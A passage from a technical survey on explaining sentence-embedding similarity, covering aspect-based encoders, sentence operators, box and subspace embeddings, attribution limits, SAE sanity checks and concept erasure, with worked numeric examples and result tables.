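$$\text{sim}(x,y) = \sum_k \frac{\lVert F_k\rVert\,\lVert F'_k\rVert}{\lVert e_x\rVert\,\lVert e_y\rVert}\;\text{sim}(F_k,F'_k).$$

A part's length therefore limits how much it can affect the overall score. If all 384 numbers had about the same size, the negation part would have a weight of $16/384 \approx 0.04$, and a drop in its similarity from 1 to −0.3 would lower the score by only 0.05. This fits the cheese example, where S3BERT's overall score is 0.77 and the original encoder's is 0.80. The negation part clearly reflects the difference between the sentences, but their overall similarity score is still high.

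The residual, or unnamed part, is a bigger problem for the explanation. On the STS benchmark, the similarity of the residuals alone has a rank correlation of 0.993 with the overall score. Deleting all 15 named parts would therefore leave the sentence pairs in nearly the same order, although those parts can describe how two sentences differ.

The names are also inexact. "Recruits are talking to an officer" and "An officer is talking to the recruits" swap roles and contain no negation, yet their negation parts are less similar (0.90) than their semantic role parts (0.96). The role parts also score 0.96 on a pair in which a dog teases a monkey and the monkey teases the dog, which people rated 0.63 out of 1. A part can apparently predict role scores fairly well on ordinary pairs by tracking who is mentioned, much as a probe can exploit a confound. A name like "semantic roles" is justified only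 to the extent that the part's scores track roles on new data, including pairs that differ only in roles.

The parser's errors are harder to detect, because the parser supplied the scores for testing as well as for training. If it misses a certain kind of negation, S3BERT scores higher for missing it too. Opitz and Frank repeated the experiment with an older parser that scored more than 20 points lower on AMR benchmarks, and the correlations fell by only 1 to 3 points. This suggests that the method can learn from imperfect graphs, but not that the learned aspects are correct.

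### Who chooses the aspects?

S3BERT can't detect differences in tone or politeness because none of its 15 measures covers them. XPLAINSIM lets users define their own measures, such as the overlap in named entities, and train a part of the embedding for each. But users need to know in advance which differences matter, and these vary by task. For example, similarity in S3BERT's quantity part correlated at 0.52 with human ratings of ordinary sentence pairs, but at −0.04 with ratings of how similar two arguments are. Using graph scores, Opitz and colleagues also found that differences in negation and named entities predicted human judgements of similarity better than judgements of relatedness.

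The groups can also be learned. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns them without labels, though not specifically for sentence embeddings. Most of the groups are interpretable, but the division is still too coarse. *iBERT* (2025) builds each token vector as a sparse mixture of "sense vectors", each of which depends on a single word. One can then trace a sentence embedding back to its words without undoing the mixing between layers, although a transformer still sets the weights of the mixture. With both methods, someone has to work out afterwards what the learned parts mean.

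### Adding and subtracting sentences

Some operations on embeddings can also correspond to operations on sentences. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Continuous and Discrete Spaces*, trained an encoder called InterSent to have this property. One small network takes the embeddings of two sentences and outputs an embedding for their fusion, a sentence that contains the information in both. Another outputs an embedding for their difference, which is what remains of one sentence after removing the content of the other. A third outputs an embedding for a compressed version of a sentence. A decoder then turns the resulting vector into words.

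Training combines a contrastive loss, which pulls the computed vector towards the embedding of the correct output sentence, with a generative loss, which trains the decoder to write that sentence. Huang and colleagues also trained operators and decoders for other encoders without changing those encoders' embeddings. The scores for fusion and difference are ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the expected wording the output contains in the right order. The last column gives the average correlation with human similarity ratings.

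| Encoder | Fusion | Difference | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterSent | 82.2 | 64.3 | 77.2 |
| InterSent with plain addition and subtraction | 59.0 | 62.3 | 77.5 |
| Same data, contrastive loss only | 46.9 | 31.7 | 78.9 |
| DeCLUTR (2021) | 61.6 | 47.3 | 70.0 |

InterSent scores less than two points lower on similarity but much higher on the operations. Plain subtraction works almost as well as the learned operator, but plain addition does much worse. One likely reason is that addition gives the same vector in either order, while the wording of a fused sentence depends on which sentence comes first.

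ROUGE can miss changes in meaning. Huang and colleagues fused a sentence about wanting to do more than straight news with "They hired comedians who were talented vocalists", then subtracted the first sentence. The result was "They wanted to hire talented comedians who were more vocal", which uses much the same words but no longer means that anyone was hired or could sing. The operators also don't explain the similarity score. They can be used to find what one vector contains that another doesn't, but the decoder that produces the answer can add content of its own.

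Ordinary encoders may already have some of this structure. *Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings* (Bansal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 of them against six criteria, using about 192,000 synthetic examples. Sentence-BERT models met the criteria most consistently, ahead of large language models. One criterion is that a sentence $O$ with only the content shared by $A$ and $B$ should be at least as similar to $A$ as $B$ is. But word counts can also meet this criterion, so meeting it doesn't require representing how the words combine. If $A$ and $B$ have four content words each and share three, their cosine is 0.75, while the cosine of $A$ with the three shared words is $3/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.87$.

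### Boxes for entailment

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, but entailment isn't. "A man is playing a guitar" entails "A person is making music", while the reverse doesn't hold. A box embedding can represent this because it gives each text a region instead of a point. For each dimension, the encoder outputs a centre and a width, which together define a box. More general texts should get larger boxes that contain those of more specific texts. The degree to which text $a$ entails text $b$ is the share of $a$'s box that lies inside $b$'s:

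$$p(b \mid a) = \frac{\text{Vol}(A \cap B)}{\text{Vol}(A)}.$$

Here is an invented example in two dimensions, where volume is simply area:

| Text | Horizontal range | Vertical range | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is making music | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 | 12 |
| A man is playing a guitar | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 2 |
| A person is standing outdoors | 2 to 6 | 0 to 2 | 8 |

The guitar box lies entirely inside the music box, so the guitar sentence entails the music sentence with a score of $2/2 = 1$. The score in the other direction is $2/12 \approx 0.17$. The guitar and outdoors boxes overlap in an area of 1, which gives a score of 0.5 from guitar to outdoors and 0.125 from outdoors to guitar, so neither sentence entails the other.

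Boxes are hard to train because when two don't touch, moving one slightly leaves the overlap at zero, so the loss doesn't indicate which way to move it. Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *PROMPT2BOX* by using a smoothed version of the overlap. They trained an encoder on about 203,000 examples, many of them chains of increasingly general prompts that GPT-4.1 wrote. They compared it with an ordinary vector encoder trained on the same data, and also tried hyperbolic embeddings, which use a curved space suited to hierarchies.

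| Embedding | Human similarity (STS) | Entailment among given options | Finding a more specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 0.835 | 0.725 | 0.640 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.820 | 0.978 | 0.659 |
| Boxes | 0.760 | 0.868 | 0.738 |

Boxes are best at finding a related but more specific prompt in a whole collection, and worst at matching human similarity ratings. Some of this weakness may arise because Bhuiya and colleagues measured similarity by the volume of the overlap, which favours large boxes. In the example above, the guitar sentence has an overlap of 2 with itself, while the music and outdoors sentences have an overlap of 4 with each other.

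The volume of a box should shrink as a prompt becomes more specific, so it can be read as a measure of specificity. Volume was a better predictor than prompt length of how well language models answer a prompt. But when four people judged which of two prompts was more specific, with "equally specific" as a third option, they agreed only 45.3% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. This disagreement makes it hard to verify that volume measures specificity.

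### Distributions and subspaces

A probability distribution can play the same role as a box, with a wide distribution for a general text and a narrow one for a specific text. Vilnis and McCallum (2014), in *Word Representations via Gaussian Embedding*, did this for words, comparing them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is asymmetric. For two bell curves with the same centre and widths $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$, it is

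$$D(a \,\|\, b) = \ln\frac{\sigma_b}{\sigma_a} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{2\sigma_b^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

For curves with widths of 1 and 2, the divergence is 0.32 from the narrow curve to the wide one and 0.81 from the wide curve to the narrow one. Yoda, Tsukagoshi and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to whole sentences in *Sentence Representations via Gaussian Embedding*, and could estimate which of two sentences entails the other.

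Negation needs a different kind of region, because the space outside a box isn't a box. NevIR showed that ordinary retrievers handle negation badly. *LogiCoL* (2025) compares queries such as "films set in Libya and Tunisia" with "films set in Libya, but not in Tunisia". No film fits both, yet the similarity scores for the two kinds of query had a correlation of 0.88.

*Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2025) represents each text as a subspace, which contains every combination of a set of directions. Suppose a space has three perpendicular directions, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. If "man on a boat" has the directions $x_1$ and $x_2$, and "is fishing" has $x_1$ and $x_3$, then "man fishing on a boat" is their shared direction, $x_1$. It lies entirely within "man on a boat" but covers only one of its two directions. "Not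 a man on a boat" is the remaining direction, $x_3$.

On entailment tests with negated statements, ordinary vectors reached an AUC of 49% to 69%, where guessing gives 50%. Subspaces stayed above 90% without any training on negation. For search, a system would still have to recognise the "not" in a query before it could apply the operation. A subspace or a box can also show that one text is more general than another without showing which property makes it more general.

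### Splitting the text before embedding it

Another option is to divide the text instead of changing the encoder. *Natural Language Decompositions of Implicit Content Enable Better Text Representations* (2023) uses a language model to write statements that a text implies, and embeds each one separately. For example, "They've cut the bus service again" might yield "The bus service has been cut before" and "The writer is unhappy about the cut" (an invented example). If a program then matches the statements of two texts, a reader can see which claims they share, in plain sentences and without a fixed list of aspects.

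*Description-Based Text Similarity* (Ravfogel, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2023) matches whole texts with abstract descriptions of their content. A search for "a company abandons a merger" should find a report about two particular firms, even if the report uses none of those words. Existing embeddings did poorly at this, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained a new encoder on correct and incorrect descriptions written by a language model, and it did considerably better.

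Encoders may also handle short statements better, since Michail and colleagues found that accuracy on small changes of meaning was lower for paragraphs than for single sentences. But each statement still has an ordinary embedding, so splitting a text into statements won't distinguish "The dog bit the man" from "The man bit the dog" if the encoder gives them nearly the same vector. The language model can also write statements that the text doesn't support. An entailment model could filter out many of these, as in the proposition study by Li and colleagues, but it would check the statements against the text, not against the embedding.

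## How can an explanation be tested against the model's behaviour?

Checking an explanation against the two texts shows only whether it is plausible. To find out whether it is faithful, researchers use it to predict what the encoder will do and then check the prediction. Every such test misses some kinds of error, so a wrong explanation can pass one test and fail another.

### Adding up the contributions

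If an attribution is supposed to explain a score of 0.82, its entries should add up to 0.82. If they don't, the explanation has left something out, which often happens with lists of shared SAE features. A correct total doesn't guarantee that the individual entries are right, as the two different tables for hot and cold coffee showed.

Readers also rarely see all the contributions to a score. In Bouchacourt and Brison's medical retriever, the contributions of all shared features add up exactly to the score, but their examples list only four features per passage. For the query about kidney stones, these four account for about three quarters of each passage's score. For the query about newborns, they account for 53% of the score of the passage about acne and only 35% of the score of the passage with the answer.

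### Deleting a word

An attribution can disagree with the result of deleting a word and embedding the text again, even when both are correct. Suppose a model embeds a text by averaging its word vectors. Text A has two words with the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and text B has one word with the vector $(1,0)$. The average for A is $(0.5, 0.5)$, so its dot product with B is 0.5. All of this comes from A's first word, because the second word's vector is at right angles to B's. Yet deleting the second word raises the score to 1, because A's average becomes $(1,0)$.

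The score rises because mean pooling divides by the number of words. If a text has $n$ words, a score of $S$, and a word that contributes $c_i$, then deleting that word changes the score by

$$S' - S = \frac{S - n\,c_i}{n-1},$$

as long as the other words' vectors stay the same. In the example, this gives $(0.5 - 0)/1 = 0.5$. The score stays the same only if the deleted word contributes exactly the average share, $S/n$. If both words of A had the vector $(1,0)$, each would contribute 0.5 to a score of 1, and deleting either would change nothing.

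An attribution divides the score of the original text among its words, while a deletion test compares that text with one that has a word missing. In this simple case, the two methods still rank the words in the same order, because the score falls further when the deleted word contributed more. In a real encoder, deleting a word also changes the vectors of the remaining words, so the rankings can differ.

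Replacing the word instead of deleting it keeps the length the same. Replacing A's second word with a zero vector leaves the dot product at 0.5, which matches the attribution. The cosine still rises from 0.71 to 1, because A's average vector now points in the same direction as B's. No real word has a zero vector in every context, so any replacement word makes its own contribution. Deletion can also leave a fragment such as "The chased the cat", which the encoder may process differently from ordinary text.

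### What a complete attribution can't guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the gap between attribution and behaviour is a general problem. Their theorems cover methods with two properties. The first is completeness, here with the model's average output on some baseline inputs $X$ as the reference for the contributions $\Phi_j$:

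$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X).$$

The second property is linearity. If the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

Suppose someone wants to use an attribution to find out how the output changes when one feature moves by up to $\delta$, and has two possibilities in mind, such as "it stays the same" and "it rises". The main theorem makes two assumptions:

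- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline's values for it lie outside the range of movement in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It has to include models that behave in either of the two ways inside that range, combined with any simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size normally meet this condition.

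Let specificity be the user's worst-case chance of being right about models of the first kind, and sensitivity the worst-case chance for the second. Then, for any way of drawing conclusions from the attribution,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A coin flip already reaches 1, with 0.5 for each.

A feature's contribution can satisfy completeness without showing how strongly the model responds to small changes in that feature. Suppose a model has a single feature, with value 1 and baseline 0. Completeness then requires the contribution to be $f(1) - f(0)$. This is zero for a model that outputs 1 everywhere. It is also zero for a model whose output falls from 1 at the baseline to 0 at 0.8, then rises steeply and passes through 1 again when the feature equals 1. Changing the feature slightly from 1 has no effect on the first model's output but a large effect on the second's.

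These are worst cases, and attributions might be more reliable for a particular trained network. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found that, for a family of very simple curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the model's response more than a quarter of the time. In their experiments with neural networks trained on tables and images, integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing.

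The theorem also applies to some explanations of similarity. With one text fixed, the row totals of an exact integrated-Jacobian table are the integrated gradients of the score with respect to the other text. A total of zero for "not" therefore doesn't show that the encoder ignores the word.

The theorems leave several options open. Attributions can be reliable for linear models, and plain gradients correctly describe the effect of extremely small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on changed inputs. For sentence pairs, this can be cheap. One could test the table entry for word $i$ of text $x$ and word $j$ of text $y$ by deleting the words separately and together:

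$$D_{ij} = S(x,y) - S(x_{-i},y) - S(x,y_{-j}) + S(x_{-i},y_{-j}).$$

For an encoder that added up fixed word vectors, $D_{ij}$ would equal the dot product of the two words' vectors. Mean pooling and context would still make the results differ somewhat from an attribution. For texts of 12 and 10 words, the full deletion table takes only 24 runs of the encoder, one for each of the 22 shortened texts and one for each original.

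*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit on ranking strongly correlated features by importance. The order can differ between equally good models, so no single ranking is right for all of them. An accurate explanation of one encoder may therefore be wrong for a retrained version that performs just as well.

### Keeping the rankings

To test a method that rebuilds embeddings from features, researchers can search with the rebuilt vectors. If the rankings stay nearly the same as with the original embeddings, the features contain most of the information the score depends on. Park and colleagues used this test for their SAEs.

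Passing doesn't show that the features are meaningful, because much cruder methods also pass. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, deleted a random half of the numbers from the embeddings of six encoders. They also halved the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA). The table shows the percentage of original performance that remained.

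| Encoder | Search, random half | Search, PCA | Classification, random half | Classification, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 97.7 | 99.4 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| Contriever | 87.3 | 77.3 | 95.4 | 98.5 |
| E5-large | 95.9 | 90.6 | 97.7 | 99.8 |
| E5-Mistral | 99.6 | 100.6 | 98.2 | 100.4 |
| MiniLM | 94.6 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Sentence-T5 | 95.9 | 100.2 | 97.8 | 99.9 |

Apart from Contriever in search, every encoder lost less than 6% of its performance when a random half of its numbers was deleted. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) likewise found no important difference between keeping the first numbers of a vector and keeping random ones. The encoders and measures differ from those in Park and colleagues' experiment, but random deletion would be a useful baseline for any reconstruction. A list of 32 readable features that preserves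 80% of search performance is less impressive if a random half of the raw numbers preserves 95%.

Takeshita and colleagues suggest that randomly deleting dimensions does little harm because it removes harmful dimensions along with useful ones. When they removed one dimension at a time, they found many whose removal slightly improved performance, such as 430 of E5-large's 1,024 dimensions on the classification tasks. Three other properties of the embeddings didn't explain the result: crowding into a narrow cone, correlated dimensions, and a few dimensions with extreme values.

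A simpler explanation may be enough. If the numbers in two embeddings behaved like independent random draws, deleting half of 1,024 would typically change a cosine near zero by only $1/\sqrt{1024} \approx 0.03$, and a high cosine by less. The "harmful" dimensions could also be mostly noise, since removing any one of them from E5-large changed its average classification score by well under 0.001. More than 20% of MPNet's dimensions were harmful on five of 13 search datasets, but chance could explain this. If every dimension had a 40% chance of being harmful on each dataset, about 22% would be harmful on exactly five.

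Given this result, if deleting a single dimension doesn't change performance, the dimension may still carry information that many others also carry. The result doesn't hold for every use of a vector. When Takeshita and colleagues removed half of the final vector that the language model Llama 3.1 uses to choose its next word, the model's score on mathematical word problems fell from 76% to about 1%.

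### Untrained and partly random networks

An explanation of what an encoder has learned should look different for an untrained encoder. Conneau and colleagues showed why this control is useful when their probes detected a replaced word as well from an untrained network as from a trained one.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the token vectors of Pythia language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on those of the same models with random parameters. A language model described each SAE feature, then used the description to judge which marked words had activated the feature. For the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The descriptions failed only when each occurrence of a word got a new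 random starting vector.

Features of a random network can be easy to describe because the text itself has structure. For example, a feature that responds to a single word is easy to name, and a random network can pass the word's identity from layer to layer. Heap and colleagues found that features of the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to more varied tokens. A high description score therefore doesn't show that training produced a feature, but the range of tokens the feature responds to may help show whether it did.

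In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the SAE instead of the network. In one version, the features' directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move only slightly from those values, and in a third, the part of the SAE that decides when a feature activates was random. On language models, these SAEs scored up to 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.73 on a test of whether editing features changes specific facts in the model's output, where fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. They were somewhat worse at reconstruction, explaining 79% of the variance compared with 85%.

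Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features. BatchTopK, for example, found three of the 3,200. The fourth design, plain top-k, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, top-k found 43% and the other designs found 7% to 9%, mostly the most common features.

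This matters for sentence embeddings because Park and colleagues used BatchTopK, and Bouchacourt and Brison used the top-k design. But sentence embeddings may be easier or harder to decompose than these artificial vectors, and published work on sentence encoders seems to include no comparable controls. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs of different sizes share most of their common features, which is somewhat reassuring because fixed random directions would not match across SAEs.

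The same control would also work for explanations that draw lines between matching words. An untrained encoder probably also gives two occurrences of "coffee" similar vectors, because both start from the same entry in its embedding table. If so, the method would draw the same convincing line for the untrained encoder.

### Removing a property

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property that a probe can read, by removing the property and measuring how the model's performance changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Amnesic Probing*, using BERT's token vectors. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until probes did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They then had BERT predict words from the altered vectors.

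They included two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, since any damage to a vector may lower performance. The second gives the missing labels back to the model, which should restore performance if nothing else important was removed.

Probes could easily detect some properties that BERT did not need for predicting words. One probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but BERT's word-prediction accuracy stayed at 94% after this information was removed. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions, though six properties are few for estimating a correlation.

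The weak point was the removal method, INLP. To erase grammatical relations, such as subject and object, Elazar and colleagues used it to remove 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with INLP and two gentler methods. The table shows the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly after losing the property, then after losing the same number of random directions. With nothing removed, BERT predicted 94.1% correctly.

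| Method | Grammatical relations | Detailed part of speech | Basic part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so the drops in those two cases don't show whether BERT uses grammar. The gentler methods give clearer evidence that BERT uses all three properties, but their effects are much smaller.

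Mean projection removes the directions that separate the average vector of each class from the rest. *LEACE* (2023) proves why averages are the right target: a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

$$r(e) = e - W^{+} P\, W (e - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all vectors and $W$ whitens them. $P$ picks out the part correlated with the property, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening before the formula subtracts that part. For a yes/no property, the formula removes a single direction.

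The guarantee covers only linear probes. In the earlier example where negation could be detected only from the product of two numbers, sentences with and without negation already have the same average embedding, so LEACE would change nothing.

After LEACE, documents with and without the property have the same average dot product with any query. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that two groups with equal average scores can still rank differently, so equal averages may not be enough for search, even with a linear score. Suppose four documents with the property score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and all documents without it score 0. Both averages are zero, but a document with the property outranks one without it three times out of four.

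The experiment in *LEACE* closest to sentence embeddings trains a classifier to predict people's professions from BERT's first-token vectors for their short biographies. Erasing gender from the vectors lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%, but cut the typical gap between women and men in how often it recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084, which shows that the classifier had been using gender. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, possibly because gender can remain readable among people in the same profession even after the average vectors for women and men are equal overall. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes LEACE's guarantee from a stricter one that must hold within each category of the task.

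A similar test for a sentence encoder would be to erase a property such as sentence length and check whether the rankings change more than they do after removing random directions. This takes more than one random draw, because *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that results for random directions vary so much that a lucky draw can make a relevant property look irrelevant. The random directions should also carry about as much variance as the erased one. Otherwise, erasing a high-variance direction could change the rankings more than the random removals do, even if the property itself is irrelevant.

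Removing an SAE feature also doesn't show that its label is correct. If switching off a feature labelled "economics" changes the score, the direction matters, but the feature might respond to formal reports of any kind. Removal shows only that the model needs a component. To test whether the component is enough to produce an effect, researchers use activation patching, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains.

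### Predicting what the model will do

A useful explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour. In Park and colleagues' study, students could use feature descriptions to predict SimLM's behaviour, including its mistakes.

Language models can make many more such predictions, but the results depend on the model. Bouchacourt and Brison had three small language models predict from written descriptions whether a feature would be active in a text. The correlation between two models' predictions ranged from 0.49 to 0.83, and fell to between 0.17 and 0.56 when the models saw example texts instead of descriptions. On every dataset, SAE features were easier to predict than the coordinates of the original embeddings, and this comparison is more informative than a score alone.

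A wrong explanation of how a model works can still produce good predictions of its behaviour. Suppose an encoder compares texts by topic. Someone who thought it counted shared nouns would still predict many of its rankings correctly, because texts on the same topic share nouns. Distinguishing the two explanations requires texts for which they predict different rankings.

### Agreement with human explanations

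Researchers can also compare explanations with ones that people wrote. Opitz and colleagues describe two similarity datasets. In iSTS (interpretable semantic textual similarity), annotators say how segments of two sentences are related and how similar they are, which suits methods that link words. For "A man plays a guitar" and "A man plays a flute", they might mark the men as equivalent and the instruments as similar (an invented example). In C-STS (conditional semantic textual similarity), people rate how similar two sentences are in one particular respect, such as the activity or the number of people, so this dataset suits methods that divide similarity into aspects.

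Agreement with such annotations measures plausibility, because the annotators explain their own judgement and know nothing about the encoder. Suppose an encoder ignores roles and gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" a similarity score of 0.98. Annotators would explain that the sentences differ in who bites whom. A faithful explanation of the score would contradict theirs, because the roles made almost no difference to it.

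The annotations can still show whether an encoder and people agree for the same reasons, but only once other tests have shown that the explanations are faithful. A better way to test the explanation method itself is to train a model on a task with a known answer, as Vasileiou and Eberle did with shared nouns.

### Many kinds of evidence, or only causal tests?

No method is guaranteed to be faithful, so Opitz and colleagues suggest treating methods as "independent pieces of evidence" instead of looking for the one right explanation. For example, they cite three studies that used different methods and support the view that similarity models give too little weight to negation.

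Such agreement is stronger evidence when the methods' errors are independent. If three methods each have a 30% chance of supporting a false claim, and their errors are independent, all three will support it only 2.7% of the time. If they share the same flaw, the figure can be as high as 30%. A linear probe and LEACE share such a flaw, since both would miss a negation that shows up only in the product of two of the embedding's numbers.

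A stricter position is that only causal tests, which change something and measure the effect, justify claims about how a model works. Elazar and colleagues come close to this position when they argue that probing results can't support conclusions about a model's behaviour. The phrase example strongly supports their view. But causal tests can be wrong too. Elazar and colleagues' own removal method later failed its random control, and the patching study of repeated words put a filler word in the wrong place.

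The stricter position seems right for claims that an encoder uses a property to compute its score. A removal or patching experiment with good controls can establish such a claim, whereas probing, decoding and agreement with annotators cannot. Other methods are still needed to find properties worth testing. The negation example also fits this view, because NevIR, the most direct of the three studies, is a causal test that changes the input. But it doesn't show which part of the encoder is responsible for the failures.

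The table compares the main families of methods. The last column lists tests that seem to be missing from published work on sentence encoders.

| Method | Passed | Failed or passed only in part | Not yet run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | New texts; for some properties, comparison with an untrained network or texts of equal length | An untrained network did as well at revealing replaced words | Erasing a property from a contrastively trained encoder and measuring the change in rankings |
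| Decoding into text | Exact recovery of many short texts; editing the vector changes the text as expected | Details such as drug names and patient numbers | Recovering who did what in unlikely sentences |
| SAE features | People predicted rankings; removing groups of shared features lowered the score | Reconstructions preserved rankings only in part | Comparison with an untrained sentence encoder or a partly random SAE |
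| Matching final token vectors | Accounts for the whole score in late-interaction models | Linked words that a noun-counting model had learned to ignore | Comparison with an untrained encoder |
| Token-pair attribution | Completeness in specially trained encoders; most links in the noun-counting task | Completeness in unmodified encoders | Deleting pairs of words and comparing the effects with the table |
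| Question-based embeddings | The score follows exactly from the answers | About a quarter of the classifiers' "yes" answers were wrong by the language model's standard | People predicting rankings from the questions |
| Named aspects | Trained parts track graph scores on new sentences | The part for roles barely reacts to swapped roles | Comparison with human ratings of each aspect |
| Activation patching | Other researchers confirmed three of four attention heads for repeated words | The fourth head, after a correction to the code | Negation, roles and large encoders |
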